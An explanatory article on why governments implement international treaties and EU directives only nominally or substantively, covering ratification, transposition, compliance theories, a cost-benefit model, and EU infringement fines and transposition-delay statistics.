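# Nominal and substantive implementation of international commitments by national governments

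## The steps from signing a commitment to carrying it out

A government implements an international commitment by turning a promise to other governments into rules, and then into conduct, within its own borders. The promise is usually a treaty, a written agreement between states under international law. Many treaties on arms, trade, pollution, human rights and other subjects require others besides the signing governments to change what they do. A treaty on river pollution, for example, works only if tanneries and sewage plants discharge less. After diplomats agree to the treaty, a cabinet, a parliament, a ministry, an inspectorate and the courts all have a part in carrying it out, and the commitment can stall at any of them.

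Implementation is nominal when a government promises or completes formal steps, such as ratifying a treaty, passing a law or naming an authority, but the required change in behaviour does not follow. It is substantive when officials apply and enforce the national measures, so that the people and bodies concerned do what the commitment requires. Scholars call a persistent gap between formal policy and practice "decoupling". The two can look alike from abroad for years, because anyone can look up a ratification or a statute but few outsiders see whether practice has changed.

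### Negotiation, signature and ratification

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out most of the rules for making treaties. Government delegates negotiate a text and then adopt it, which requires the consent of every participating state or, at an international conference, normally a two-thirds vote. Adoption does not bind any state, but the negotiators may already have weakened the commitment, because their wording determines how much states will have to do later. *Domestic Compliance with International Environmental Agreements* (Roginko, 1994), a review of earlier research, describes states that negotiate terms vague enough to let them carry on as before, and then claim to comply.

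Next, a minister or ambassador signs the treaty, often subject to ratification. Such a signature does not commit the state to the treaty's terms, but the state must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. A government can stay in this position for a very long time. The United States signed the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity and had still not ratified it when *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) mentioned the case.

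Ratification is the act by which a state formally consents to be bound by a treaty it has signed. It takes place when the government deposits a document with whoever keeps the treaty's records, often the UN Secretary-General. The parliamentary vote that people often call ratification is a domestic step that comes before this. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, the interval after signature gives a government time to win approval at home and to pass the laws that the treaty will need. The government may fail to win that approval. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and a president who has obtained it may still decline to ratify.

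A state may also ratify a treaty with reservations, which are statements made on joining that exclude or change some of the treaty's obligations for that state. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties rules out reservations that the treaty prohibits or that are incompatible with its object and purpose, but it leaves enforcing these limits largely to the other parties. A party that does not object to a reservation within twelve months is generally treated as having accepted it. Even ratification without reservations may have no immediate effect, since many treaties enter into force only after a fixed number of states have joined.

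Once the treaty is in force, each party must perform it in good faith, and Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a party from using its own law to justify a failure to perform. If a parliament refuses to pass the necessary statute, the state is therefore still bound by the treaty and is in breach of it.

### From treaty to national law

A treaty that binds a state does not necessarily bind the businesses in it, such as a tannery. *The Domestication of International Commitments* (Raustiala, 1995) compares how six wealthy countries make treaty obligations domestically binding. The differences reflect two philosophies of law. Monists regard international and national law as one system, so a treaty can in principle take effect at home without further legislation. Dualists regard them as separate systems, so the legislature has to write the obligation into national law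 through an act of transformation, usually a statute.

In Britain, the clear dualist case, the Crown (in practice the cabinet) makes treaties, but only Parliament can write their terms into domestic law. In France, the constitution ranks a ratified and published treaty above ordinary statutes, provided the other party applies it too. The United States is in between. Its constitution makes treaties part of the law of the land, but since an 1829 Supreme Court decision, American courts have distinguished self-executing treaties, which judges can apply directly, from those that need an act of Congress first.

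Even where judges can apply a treaty directly, the legislature may still have to act, and the government still needs inspectors. The French parliament must approve any treaty that modifies domestic law. In the United States, Raustiala's survey found that most important treaties, and nearly all environmental ones, needed legislation. Italy's highest ordinary court held that judges could apply the European Convention on Human Rights directly, except for provisions too general to yield a specific rule.

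The legislature can stop the process here by doing nothing, or it can change the wording of the obligation. An Italian statute typically attaches the treaty itself as a schedule and orders its application, whereas a British act may restate the obligation in other words, which gives drafters more chances to leave something out. In both Britain and the United States, a later act that plainly conflicts with a treaty prevails in the national courts while the obligation to other states continues, so a country can fall into breach decades after implementing the treaty properly.

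### Directives and regulations

A European Union directive binds member states to a result and leaves the form and methods to them. The working-time directive, for example, sets mandatory rest periods and a weekly limit on hours, and each country writes its own law to secure them. Writing a directive into national law is called transposition. The deadline is generally within two years, according to *European Union directives*, a summary in EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database. The government must send its measures to the European Commission by that deadline. If it does not, the Commission can open an infringement procedure, which may lead to a case before the Court of Justice and a fine. Member states accepted the obligation to transpose directives when they joined the EU, so they do not ratify each one.

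An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, without transposition into national law. Legislators sometimes prefer a regulation because it keeps the rules uniform, as in the case of machinery safety. A 2006 directive set the safety requirements for machines on the European market. The European Parliament's *Revision of the Machinery Directive (REFIT)* records that the Commission proposed replacing it with a regulation partly to end differences of interpretation that had arisen from transposition. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) gives the same reason, stating that the rules must be uniform and leave no room for "divergent implementation by Member States".

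The new machinery rules generally apply from 20 January 2027, but national governments still have much to do. EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace-safety agency, lists requirements for the national authorities responsible for the bodies that assess whether machines comply. The law firm DWF notes that member states must also set their own penalties. Choosing a regulation therefore removes one step at which a government can delay or weaken the rules, but leaves the later steps largely unchanged.

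### Authorities, inspectors and the people who must change

The later steps begin with naming a competent authority, the national body that supervises and enforces a rule. A statute can do this in one line, but the finance ministry and parliament must then fund the authority in every budget, often long after the international negotiations have ended. Inspectors visit sites and order corrections, and the authority or a prosecutor seeks penalties against those who ignore the orders. Courts may uphold or reduce the penalties. Too few inspectors, or fines lower than the cost of complying, can prevent implementation just as a missing law can.

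The last to act are the people whose behaviour the commitment is meant to govern. This step matters more in some fields than in others. Arms-control and trade agreements mostly regulate what governments themselves do, as Roginko notes, while environmental treaties ultimately aim at firms and individuals whom no government controls directly. A ministry can stop its own conduct by issuing an order, but an order is not enough to stop the conduct of several thousand private firms.

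### A factory-safety directive in one country

An invented example shows how the steps fit together. Suppose the EU adopts a directive requiring every power press in a workshop to have a guard that stops the machine when a hand comes near. Member states have two years to transpose the directive into national law, and they must inspect the presses and penalise employers who run them unguarded. One member state has 5,000 workshops with presses, and in 1,000 of them the presses already have such guards. Firms with fewer than ten workers own 3,000 of the 5,000. The country's minister voted for the directive in Brussels, and the labour ministry starts work on a bill.

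In one scenario, an election interrupts the bill, and the new parliament passes a sound law eighteen months after the deadline. Until then, national law does not require the 4,000 workshops without guards to fit them. A worker who loses a finger in a private workshop during those months cannot rely on the directive against the employer, but a worker in an army repair depot perhaps can, because the employer is the state. According to EUR-Lex, individuals may invoke an untransposed directive against the state if its terms are unconditional, precise and meant to give them rights. Either worker may, under certain conditions, claim compensation from the state for the delay, but neither remedy gets guards fitted to the presses.

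In another version, the country passes the law on time but applies it only to firms with ten or more workers. The directive does not allow this exception, which leaves 3,000 workshops uncovered. The ministry also notifies the Commission on time, so the country looks the same as any other in a table of notified measures. Finding the omission requires comparing the definitions in the two texts, which is part of the Commission's job but takes longer than checking a date.

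A country can also pass a complete law on time and then fail to apply it. For example, parliament may copy a directive word for word and name the labour inspectorate as the competent authority, but fund no new posts. If five inspectors can each visit 100 workshops a year and the country has 5,000 workshops, each workshop can expect a visit once every ten years, and the fine may be lower than the price of a machine guard. The country then has legal compliance, because its law contains what the directive requires, but it lacks practical compliance, because the inspectorate and the workshops do not act on that law.

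These outcomes can also combine. A law may arrive late, leave out the small firms and then go unenforced against the large ones.

### Implementation, compliance and effectiveness

The share of guarded presses measures compliance with the directive, which Raustiala distinguishes from implementation and effectiveness, so it does not by itself show how well the directive works. Implementation is the process of putting a commitment into practice through legislation, regulations, institutions and enforcement. Compliance is a match between behaviour and the rule, whatever the cause. Effectiveness, in the modest sense he prefers, is the degree to which the rule brings about desired changes in behaviour. Others count a treaty as effective only if it eases the underlying problem, which is harder to establish because many other things affect the problem.

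A state can comply with an agreement without doing anything to implement it. For most of their history, the international whaling agreements set total quotas at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch, so compliance appeared nearly perfect and the quotas changed almost nothing. Evidence emerged later that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data and may have gone well over the quotas. After the Soviet collapse, factories in the successor states closed and pollution fell, so those states fully complied with many environmental treaties that they had done nothing to carry out. Scholars call an obligation shallow when it requires little or no change from what states would do anyway. In the invented country, a directive that required only a warning sign already present in every workshop would be shallow, and every workshop would comply from the first day.

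Rules can also change behaviour when they are not fully obeyed. Los Angeles breached American air-quality standards for decades. In the late 1980s the city could exceed the federal ozone limit on 180 days in a year; the official estimate for 1999 was under sixty, which was still a breach but meant much cleaner air. Speed limits work in a similar way, since most drivers exceed them somewhat but would probably go faster without them. Montana provided a rough test when it replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably. In the first months the share of drivers above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5%, and many of them were visitors from other states. Most residents changed their driving little, which suggests that the old limit had restrained a small group of drivers and that the rest would have driven at about the same speed without it.

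Measuring effectiveness therefore requires a comparison with what would have happened without the commitment, which compliance figures do not provide. Suppose that five years after the unenforced law was passed, 3,000 of the 5,000 workshops have guards, up from 1,000. The country is still in breach because 2,000 workshops have none, but another 2,000 have added them. If 1,500 of those would have bought guarded presses anyway, because manufacturers had begun to fit guards as standard, the directive accounts for the other 500. Analysts cannot observe this effect directly, so they have to estimate it, for example from a neighbouring country outside the EU or from sales trends before the directive.

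Some researchers concluded from cases like these that compliance is hardly worth studying. Putnam (2020), in *Resurrecting Compliance in Assessing Law's Impact on Behavior*, calls that an over-correction, because nobody can describe how a law affects behaviour without some idea of where the line between legal and illegal conduct lies. She adds that the text often does not settle where that line is, which makes breaches harder to count. General wording has to fit particular situations, more than one reading may be reasonable, and the accepted reading can shift with use. The drafters in Brussels, for example, may never have considered whether a man who runs a press alone in his garage has a "workshop".

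For the same reason, a gap between commitment and practice does not show what anyone intended. Roginko, following the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, reserves "violation" for intentional failures and uses "non-compliance" for those caused by inadvertence or incapacity. The law that left out 3,000 small workshops could be either. The minister may have promised their owners an exemption. The ministry may have known that five inspectors could never reach them and settled for a law it could hope to enforce. Or its lawyers may have misread the directive, in good faith, as applying only to larger employers. The statute would be identical in all three cases, so an investigator would need other evidence, such as the ministry's drafts and budget requests, to tell them apart.

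## Why governments accept obligations they do not carry out

An exemption promised to small firms, a shortage of inspectors and an honest misreading of the commitment could each produce the same defective law. Scholars disagree about which kind of cause is most common, and the right remedy depends on the cause. Funding more inspectors helps a ministry that wants to enforce the law, but does little if the minister has promised not to enforce it.

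### Ambiguity, lack of capacity and time

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and national interest, expect governments to keep a treaty only as long as it suits them. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) starts from the opposite assumption, that states tend to comply. Chayes and Chayes do not claim to have proved this, since it is hard to say how Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia should be weighed against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They find it plausible because a state need not join a treaty that harms it, and long negotiations let it shape the text. Once the treaty is in force, officials have too little time to keep reassessing whether compliance serves the state's interests, so they normally follow the rule, and anyone who proposes breaking it has to persuade colleagues who regard treaties as binding.

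If most states mean to comply, most breaches must have some cause other than a decision to cheat. One cause may be ambiguous treaty language. The 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on anti-ballistic missile systems required certain radars to stand "on the periphery of the national territory". The Soviet Union put some of them up to 400 kilometres from the border, which arguably still counted as the periphery. It later built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States accused the Soviet Union of arms-control violations every year, but Chayes and Chayes consider only the Krasnoyarsk charge to be beyond reasonable dispute.

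More precise drafting helps only up to a point. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere was two or three pages long and the later treaty on strategic arms was as thick as a telephone book, but added detail creates new loopholes. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection, the Nixon administration's lawyers devised an arrangement in which Japanese producers "volunteered" to limit their sales. The United States had imposed no quota, though the Japanese firms may well have expected one if they refused.

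Governments may also lack the capacity to carry out their obligations, which matters most where a treaty is meant to change private conduct. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but a 30% cut in sulphur dioxide depends on the owners of power stations and cars. Regulating them takes technical judgement, competent officials and money. Chayes and Chayes think it is perhaps fair to hold a state responsible for passing the necessary law, but they say that building a working regulator is difficult "quite apart from political will". On this view, many cases of nominal implementation are unfinished attempts at substantive implementation.

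Their remaining explanation is that regulatory treaties call for social and economic changes that take years, so an early inspection will find breaches by many states that are on their way to complying. Börzel (2021) writes in *Why Noncompliance* that a tight deadline may push governments to act, but one that is too tight leaves them too little time to clarify what the law requires, find the resources and change their institutions.

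Chayes and Chayes, writing as lawyers, also call these causes "defences". If the other parties accept the excuse, the state has not, strictly speaking, violated the treaty. They admit that some governments sign in bad faith. In human rights, for example, a state may join a treaty to appease a constituency at home or abroad, with little intention of carrying it out. But they think wilful breaches are infrequent.

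Their evidence for this is thin. They appeal to "a passing familiarity with foreign affairs" and to the political scientist Robert Keohane's survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations, which identified only forty theoretically interesting cases in which the government seriously considered breaking an inconvenient commitment. The survey covers only one country, a powerful one with a large bureaucracy, and the count depends on what Keohane found interesting. The radar case also shows how hard it is to tell whether a government has honestly misread an ambiguous clause or deliberately exploited it. Some observers thought that Moscow had sited the earlier radars to see how far it could go, and that Washington's silence encouraged it to build at Krasnoyarsk.

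### The objection that most treaties ask for little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call this view the managerial school because it treats breaches as problems to manage through consultation, technical help and openness, with little need for punishment. They accept its main observations, that states usually comply and that enforcement is rare, but deny that enforcement is therefore unimportant.

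"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that governments seldom spend years negotiating an agreement they expect everyone to break, so a high rate of compliance may only show that they chose easy commitments. It illustrates this with a school board that has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. A member who supported the cut attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler, in which case the number of mistakes would reveal little about the effect of the cut.

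Downs and colleagues define the depth of an agreement as how much it requires states to change what they would have done without it. The whaling quotas required almost no change. In a deep agreement, each party has more to gain by cheating while the others comply, so a greater threat of punishment is needed to deter cheating.

In a numerical example from Downs and colleagues, two countries each have tariffs of 100% and agree to lower them. If one cheats, the other returns to high tariffs for a fixed number of periods. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% reduction. Deeper cuts need the threat of longer retaliation, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, including an interest rate of 5%. The general result, that deeper cuts require more punishment, does not depend on the exact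 numbers. It does require that the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty as cuts deepen, which is plausible for tariffs but may not hold everywhere.

Researchers who looked for deep treaties, meaning those that require governments to do much more than they would have done anyway, found few that worked without enforcement. The second strategic arms agreement between Washington and Moscow allowed nuclear arsenals to grow by 50–70%, roughly what both sides already planned. Most of the reductions in ozone-depleting chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol, which required them. In trade, enforcement grew as the rules became more demanding. GATT members had used sanctions only once under its procedures. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, authorises retaliation automatically unless the offender changes its practice or pays compensation.

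The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War are awkward cases for the theory of Downs and colleagues because they made deep cuts but had no provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so nobody can say what weapons it would have built without the treaties. This is reasonable, but it also means the best counterexamples to their theory no longer count against it.

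Managerial explanations, which attribute breaches to vague terms or limited capacity, do not fit some cases. Under the naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington in the 1920s, a battle cruiser converted into an aircraft carrier could weigh up to 33,000 tons. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* each weighed nearly 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%. The treaty left some terms undefined, such as "fortification", but vague wording does not explain thousands of extra tons, and these navies clearly had the capacity to build smaller ships. Europe's subsidies for wheat flour and pasta broke trade rules that everyone understood, because producers wanted the money and governments wanted the producers' support. Members of international fisheries commissions could often have afforded to monitor their fleets but saw little point in restraining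 their own fishermen while other countries' boats ignored the limits.

Downs and colleagues chose these cases as counterexamples and do not present them as typical. They concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for compliance than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Their objection therefore shows only that high compliance with easy treaties is poor evidence of how governments would behave under a demanding one, not that most breaches are deliberate. The managerial school has no good answer to this narrower objection.

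*Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998) describes earlier work by Downs and Rocke that explains why governments that want deeper cooperation often do not agree on heavier penalties. A government that joins a trade agreement cannot tell which industries will demand protection in five years. It may have to give in to one of them, so it prefers a penalty weak enough to bear. Weak penalties make a demanding treaty too risky, so the negotiators settle for a shallower one.

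### Power, capacity and politics in the European Union

Member states of the European Union break EU law even though a standing authority enforces it and a court can fine them. Some do so far more often than others. Börzel uses a database of infringements that the European Commission recorded from 1978 onwards, which covers only the breaches the Commission found and pursued. Italy, Greece, Portugal, Belgium and France account for about half of the recorded infringements.

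No single cause explains that list. Being powerful enough to withstand the consequences of breaking the law does not, because Germany and the United Kingdom, which was a member for most of the period, complied much better than France and Italy, which were about as powerful. Poverty and weak administration do not fully explain it, because France and Italy did no better than Greece and Portugal, the two poorest of the fifteen countries that were members before 2004. Public support for the EU does not explain it either, because Denmark and the United Kingdom, where the public was sceptical, complied better than Italy and France, where support was stronger.

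Börzel explains noncompliance through power, capacity and politicisation, the last meaning the extent to which a law's burdens cause political conflict at home. Compliance depends on how heavy these burdens are, and a government can deal with them both when the member states negotiate the law and when it has to apply the law at home. Power can help or hinder compliance. A powerful state can use its votes to bargain for a law that suits it, which makes compliance easier, but it can also ignore the law later because it can withstand the sanctions. Capacity, in the form of an efficient bureaucracy, helps a government both to negotiate well and to carry out what it agreed. Politicisation can also work either way. A minister who can say that voters at home will never accept a proposal may win concessions in Brussels, but if the burdensome version passes anyway, opposition from the same voters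 makes it harder to implement.

Denmark can win concessions by pointing to its sceptical public, its efficient bureaucracy can carry out the laws that remain costly, and it has too little weight in the EU to defy the Commission for long. Italy is large and has had a less efficient administration and a more supportive public, so it gets fewer concessions, struggles to apply the law and can better withstand the pressure that follows. A 1991 directive required towns to collect and treat their waste water by the end of 2000. Two-thirds of Spain's treatment plants fell short when the directive passed, and the country planned to spend about €10.8 billion, five times its investment between 1985 and 1993. Almost two decades on, eighty urban areas in Italy still lacked adequate systems.

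This account fits more countries than any single factor does. But power and politicisation can each explain both good and bad compliance, so neither predicts much unless we know how it combines with the other factors. The account also explains differences between countries better than it explains particular breaches. An investigator who knows that Italy is powerful and badly administered still cannot tell whether a particular Italian ministry was unable or unwilling to apply a directive.

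Governments may also use implementation to reopen an argument they lost in the negotiations. A government that failed to stop a directive in Brussels passes a weak law at home, or none. *Non-Compliance with EU Directives in the Member States* (Falkner and colleagues, 2004) called this "opposition through the backdoor" and tested for it in 26 infringement cases in labour law, but found it only occasionally. Those cases cannot show how common it is in tax or migration, where governments may care more, and the finding does not show that the other breaches were innocent. In the invented country of the power presses, the minister voted for the directive, so the later failures did not continue any opposition in Brussels. He could still have promised the small firms an exemption once their owners learned what a guard would cost.

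### An illustrative model

A simple model with invented numbers shows how a government that cares only about costs and benefits might choose, and where the remedies of the two schools would act. Let B be the benefit of formal adoption, such as aid, access to a market, a better reputation or quieter critics. Let C be the cost of real implementation, p the chance that others detect a failure to implement, and S the penalty if they do. The government has three options:

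- Full implementation yields B − C.
- Nominal implementation yields B − pS, because the government collects the benefit and risks the penalty.
- Refusing the agreement yields 0.

The table gives the results when C is 10 and S is 20.

| Benefit (B) | Chance of detection (p) | Full implementation | Nominal implementation | Refusal | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | −5 | 1 | 0 | Nominal |
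| 5 | 0.4 | −5 | −3 | 0 | Refusal |
| 12 | 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | Nominal |
| 12 | 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Full |

With a benefit of 5 and a low chance of detection, the government signs and does nothing. If the chance of detection doubles, the government prefers to stay out of the agreement, so the pretence ends but no inspections take place. Increasing detection further would change nothing, because real implementation costs 10 and the agreement is worth only 5. A heavier penalty has the same effect as better detection, since the government's choice depends only on the expected penalty, pS.

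Raising the benefit alone does not produce implementation either. At a benefit of 12 with detection still at 0.2, the government joins and implements nothing, and it gains more from doing so than before. Full implementation is its best choice only when both the benefit and the expected penalty exceed the cost of implementation (B > C and pS > C). With these numbers, the second condition requires detection above 0.5. Negotiators who strengthen detection without making membership more valuable may therefore end up with fewer members and no more implementation.

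A stricter treaty may sometimes be worth having even if it loses members. Downs and colleagues suggest that a treaty could admit only states that will rarely need to break it, so that its members can set and enforce a higher standard. This might be one reason why the most demanding agreements often have few members. Downs and colleagues say they do not know whether states have to choose between wide membership and depth. In any case, a treaty with few members would be a poor solution where the states that stay out cause most of the problem.

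The managerial remedies mostly reduce C, the cost of implementation. If technical and financial help lowers C from 10 to 3, full implementation in the first row yields 2 and nominal implementation still yields 1, so the government carries out the agreement without any additional detection. But negotiators can also lower C to 3 by asking for less, and the compliance statistics would look just as good even though the agreement required less of governments.

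In a passage that Downs and colleagues quote, Chayes and Chayes argue that a high probability of discovery deters violation whether or not sanctions follow, because it reduces what the violator can expect to gain. The model as written leaves out this effect, since nominal implementation yields the whole benefit when S is 0. If a government instead loses B when others discover the breach, nominal implementation yields (1 − p)B, and full implementation is better only when pB exceeds C. That can never happen with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 10, and with a benefit of 12 it requires a detection rate above 83%. Openness without penalties can therefore be enough when the obligation's cost is low or membership is very valuable, but it is a weak deterrent for the costly agreements that Downs and colleagues have in mind.

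### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the government could bear C if it chose to. A labour ministry with five inspectors and no means of hiring more cannot fully implement an agreement. Raising p or S may then push the country out of the agreement or take money from a budget that was already too small, and neither will make the workshops safer. The model also does not cover a government that has misread the treaty and believes it is complying.

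A government is made up of departments with different interests, so it may accept an obligation that some of them oppose. Before the negotiations on the ozone layer, the American position needed clearance from the departments of Commerce and Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA, the budget office and several others. The officials who wanted a treaty may get the credit for signing it, while the cost falls on another department or on an industry with allies in parliament. Chayes and Chayes observe that opponents inside the bureaucracy usually reappear during implementation, when they argue about what the text means. A legislature may also refuse to pass a law that a minister promised in good faith. Political scientists call this "involuntary defection", and observers abroad can mistake it for deliberate defection.

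Finally, governments change. A country may get most of the benefit when it joins, while the costs continue for years and fall partly on people who had no say in the decision. In the last row of the table, the government carries out the agreement because doing so yields 2. If it loses an election to a party whose supporters own the small workshops, the political cost of inspecting them may rise from 10 to 15. Full implementation would then yield −3, while keeping the law but letting inspections lapse would still yield 0.

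## Missed deadlines and late national laws

A government can often postpone a commitment with less trouble than refusing it would cause. Outsiders can easily detect a delay by comparing the date of a national law with the deadline, and the European Union publishes detailed figures on delays. These figures are easy to misread, because member states are late with about 1% or about 60% of EU directives, depending on the measure.

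### What delay costs

The invented country's power-press law took effect eighteen months late. It could require guards only from that day on, and workers had already been injured during the delay.

Delay may also give firms in the late country an advantage over competitors elsewhere. Suppose a safety guard for a press costs €8,000 and slows the press enough to cost its owner €2,000 a year. A workshop that fits the guard eighteen months late avoids €3,000 in lost output and saves about €600 in interest on the purchase price, at 5% a year. The owner still has to buy the guard eventually, but he never has to make up the lost output he avoided. Delay should therefore matter most for obligations with continuing costs, such as extra staff or cleaner fuel. This argument rests only on incentives, since the EU's statistics record when governments report their laws and do not measure what firms gain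 from delay.

A long delay also gives opponents time to change an obligation before anyone has to comply, as has already happened with the EU's postponement of some duties in its AI Act. The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) announced a review of EU law in twelve areas, including energy, transport and the environment, which may lead to amendments or repeals. A ministry with an unfinished energy bill now has a reason to wait for the outcome of the review. If the EU relaxes the rules, firms in countries that met the deadline will have spent money on compliance that their competitors in late countries did not.

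### From the first letter to a judgment

The Commission responds to a missed deadline with the infringement procedure. It first sends the government a letter of formal notice, which normally allows two months for a reply. If the Commission is not satisfied with the reply, it can issue a reasoned opinion, which is a formal request to comply by a set date. It can then refer the case to the Court of Justice, the only body that can rule definitively that a state has broken EU law.

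The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Ireland* (2025) concerns a missed deadline. A 2019 directive gave parents and carers the right to request flexible working arrangements, among other things, and governments had three years to write it into national law.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2022 | Deadline for transposition |
| 20 September 2022 | Letter of formal notice |
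| 19 April 2023 | Reasoned opinion |
| 30 January 2024 | Commission brings the case to Court |
| 6 March 2024 | Ireland completes transposition |
| 1 August 2025 | Judgment |

Ireland admitted the breach. It had transposed part of the directive by November 2022 and passed an act in 2023, but the right to request flexible working still depended on a code of practice that officials were drafting. The government said it had used the time to negotiate with employers and unions, and that the code, which the directive did not require, would make the right easier to use. The Court rejected this defence because a state cannot use its internal circumstances to excuse a late law. A government that finds a deadline too short can ask the EU to extend it, but Ireland did not claim to have asked.

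The Irish explanation may still be true. If so, the government accepted a delay in return for a law that would work better in practice, and deadline statistics would count this as an ordinary failure. But parents and carers waited 581 days past the directive's deadline for all of it to take effect. The judgment came almost seventeen months after the wait ended, too late to shorten it, although the threat of a judgment may have done so.

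Under Article 260 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, when a state can be fined depends on the type of breach. If a government has not notified the measures that transpose a directive, the Commission can request a fine the first time it goes to Court, and the Court cannot impose more than the Commission proposes. For most other breaches, including a national law that transposes a directive wrongly, the Court first rules that the state is in breach. The Commission can request a fine only if the state does not comply with that judgment and the Commission brings a second case. A ministry short of time therefore has some incentive to notify a law that looks complete, because a faulty law exposes the state to a fine much later than a missing one.

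### How the Commission calculates fines

A fine can include a lump sum for the time before the judgment and a daily penalty for each day that the breach continues afterwards. The Commission calculates the daily penalty it will propose as follows:

Daily penalty = flat rate × seriousness × duration × country factor

The European Commission's *Annual update of data used for calculation of financial sanctions* (2026) sets the flat rate at €3,560. The seriousness factor ranges from 1 to 20. The Commission always uses 10 when a government has notified no measures, and a lower number when it has notified some. The duration factor rises with the length of the breach. The country factor compares a state's economic output with the average of the member states, and ranges from 0.03 for Malta to 6.49 for Germany.

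With these values, the daily penalty in the Irish case would be about €26,900 (3,560 × 6 × 1.5 × 0.84). This calculation uses Ireland's current country factor of 0.84. The sums the Commission requested at the time imply the other two factors, a seriousness of 6 and a duration factor of about 1.5. The Commission had asked for €14,850 a day but withdrew the request once Ireland complied. Most of the difference comes from the country factor, which was 0.55 when the formula still took account of population as well as output. If Ireland had notified nothing, the seriousness would be 10 and the penalty about €44,900 a day.

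For the lump sum, the Commission uses a lower flat rate, now €1,190, and multiplies by the number of days instead of the duration factor. The lump sum for Ireland's 581 days would be about €3.5 million, compared with the €1.9 million the Commission requested. Each country also has a minimum lump sum, currently €2.8 million for Ireland, and the Commission asks for whichever amount is higher.

The Court has fined several countries for missing the December 2021 deadline to put a directive on whistleblower protection into national law. *Penalty for Poland for failing to implement the Whistleblower Protection Act* (Ogórek, 2024) reports a lump sum of €7 million for Poland, plus €40,000 a day until it passed a law. Germany had to pay €34 million, according to heise online's *Late whistleblower protection*, or about 40 cents per resident. Delano's *Luxembourg condemned for late transposition of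 whistleblowers directive* reports that Luxembourg was 516 days late and paid €375,000, or about €730 a day. These sums are small for a national treasury, though ministers may worry more about the publicity.

The timing of the fines probably matters more than their size. A government that transposes a directive before the Commission goes to Court pays nothing, and in the Irish case this penalty-free period lasted almost eighteen months. Once the case is in Court, the lump sum covers every day since the deadline, and finishing the law no longer cancels it. In the model of a government that weighs costs and benefits, this schedule discourages indefinite refusal but does little to discourage being a year late.

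In its April 2026 communication, the European Commission promised to request higher fines and grant fewer extensions. It also said it would normally issue a reasoned opinion within six months of the first letter if the government had notified no measures, or no further ones. This would have shortened the Irish case by about a month, because that step took only seven months. The Commission then took another nine months to refer the case to the Court, which took eighteen months to decide.

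### How often governments are late

Mastenbroek (2003), in *Surviving the Deadline*, examined directives that the Netherlands had to transpose in the second half of the 1990s and found that 58% were late. For Italy, Borghetto, Franchino and Giannetti (2006) found that 75% were late. The two studies covered different directives and years, so their figures do not reliably show how the countries compare. But the Dutch figure shows that a country with an efficient bureaucracy can still miss transposition deadlines.

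Later researchers studied more countries and looked for the causes of delay. *Troubles with Transposition?* (König and Luetgert 2009) covers directives from 1986 to 2002 in fifteen member states, while *Determinants of Transposition Delay in the European Union* (Kaeding 2006) concentrates on transport. All these studies describe a period before December 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty first allowed the Court to fine a state for a missing law without a second case, so they cannot show whether that change made governments more punctual.

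The results seem much better in the latest Single Market Scoreboard, which the European Commission compiled from notifications made by 5 December 2025. In the average member state, only 1.1% of the directives due still lacked notification of complete transposition, though this was up from 0.8% a year earlier. Overdue directives were 9.7 months late on average, down from 11.9.

The percentage is low mostly because of how the Commission calculates it. The figure covers all 1,022 single-market directives in force, and governments transposed most of them long ago. A country that receives thirty new directives a year and transposes each six months late will have about fifteen outstanding at any time, a deficit of 1.5%. For the seven directives that had fallen due in the previous three months, the deficit was 61.9%. This is close to Mastenbroek's figure from the 1990s, although she studied one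 country and the Scoreboard covers 27.

Seven directives required 189 national transpositions across 27 countries, and 117 of these were missing or incomplete. The 1.1% deficit corresponds to roughly 300 incomplete transpositions across the EU, so these seven directives accounted for more than a third of the backlog. Most of the seven will probably leave the backlog within a year or two, as other directives replace them.

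The average delay can also fall when governments miss more deadlines, because each new case is only a few weeks old. The Commission attributes the fall in the average partly to governments clearing their oldest cases, which is real progress. Only twelve directives were more than two years overdue in at least one country, down from nineteen. But the backlog grew in 23 of the 27 member states during the same year.

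Differences between countries fit Börzel's explanation, based on power, capacity and politics, less neatly than we might expect. Spain had 27 directives outstanding and Poland 21. Italy, France and Hungary were among nine countries with both many missing laws and many faulty ones, but so were Germany and the Netherlands. Denmark had few laws outstanding but average or worse results on most other measures. One year's figures are too few to overturn an explanation drawn from four decades of infringements, especially when a few recent directives can move a country several places in the ranking.

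### The infringement letters of 2026

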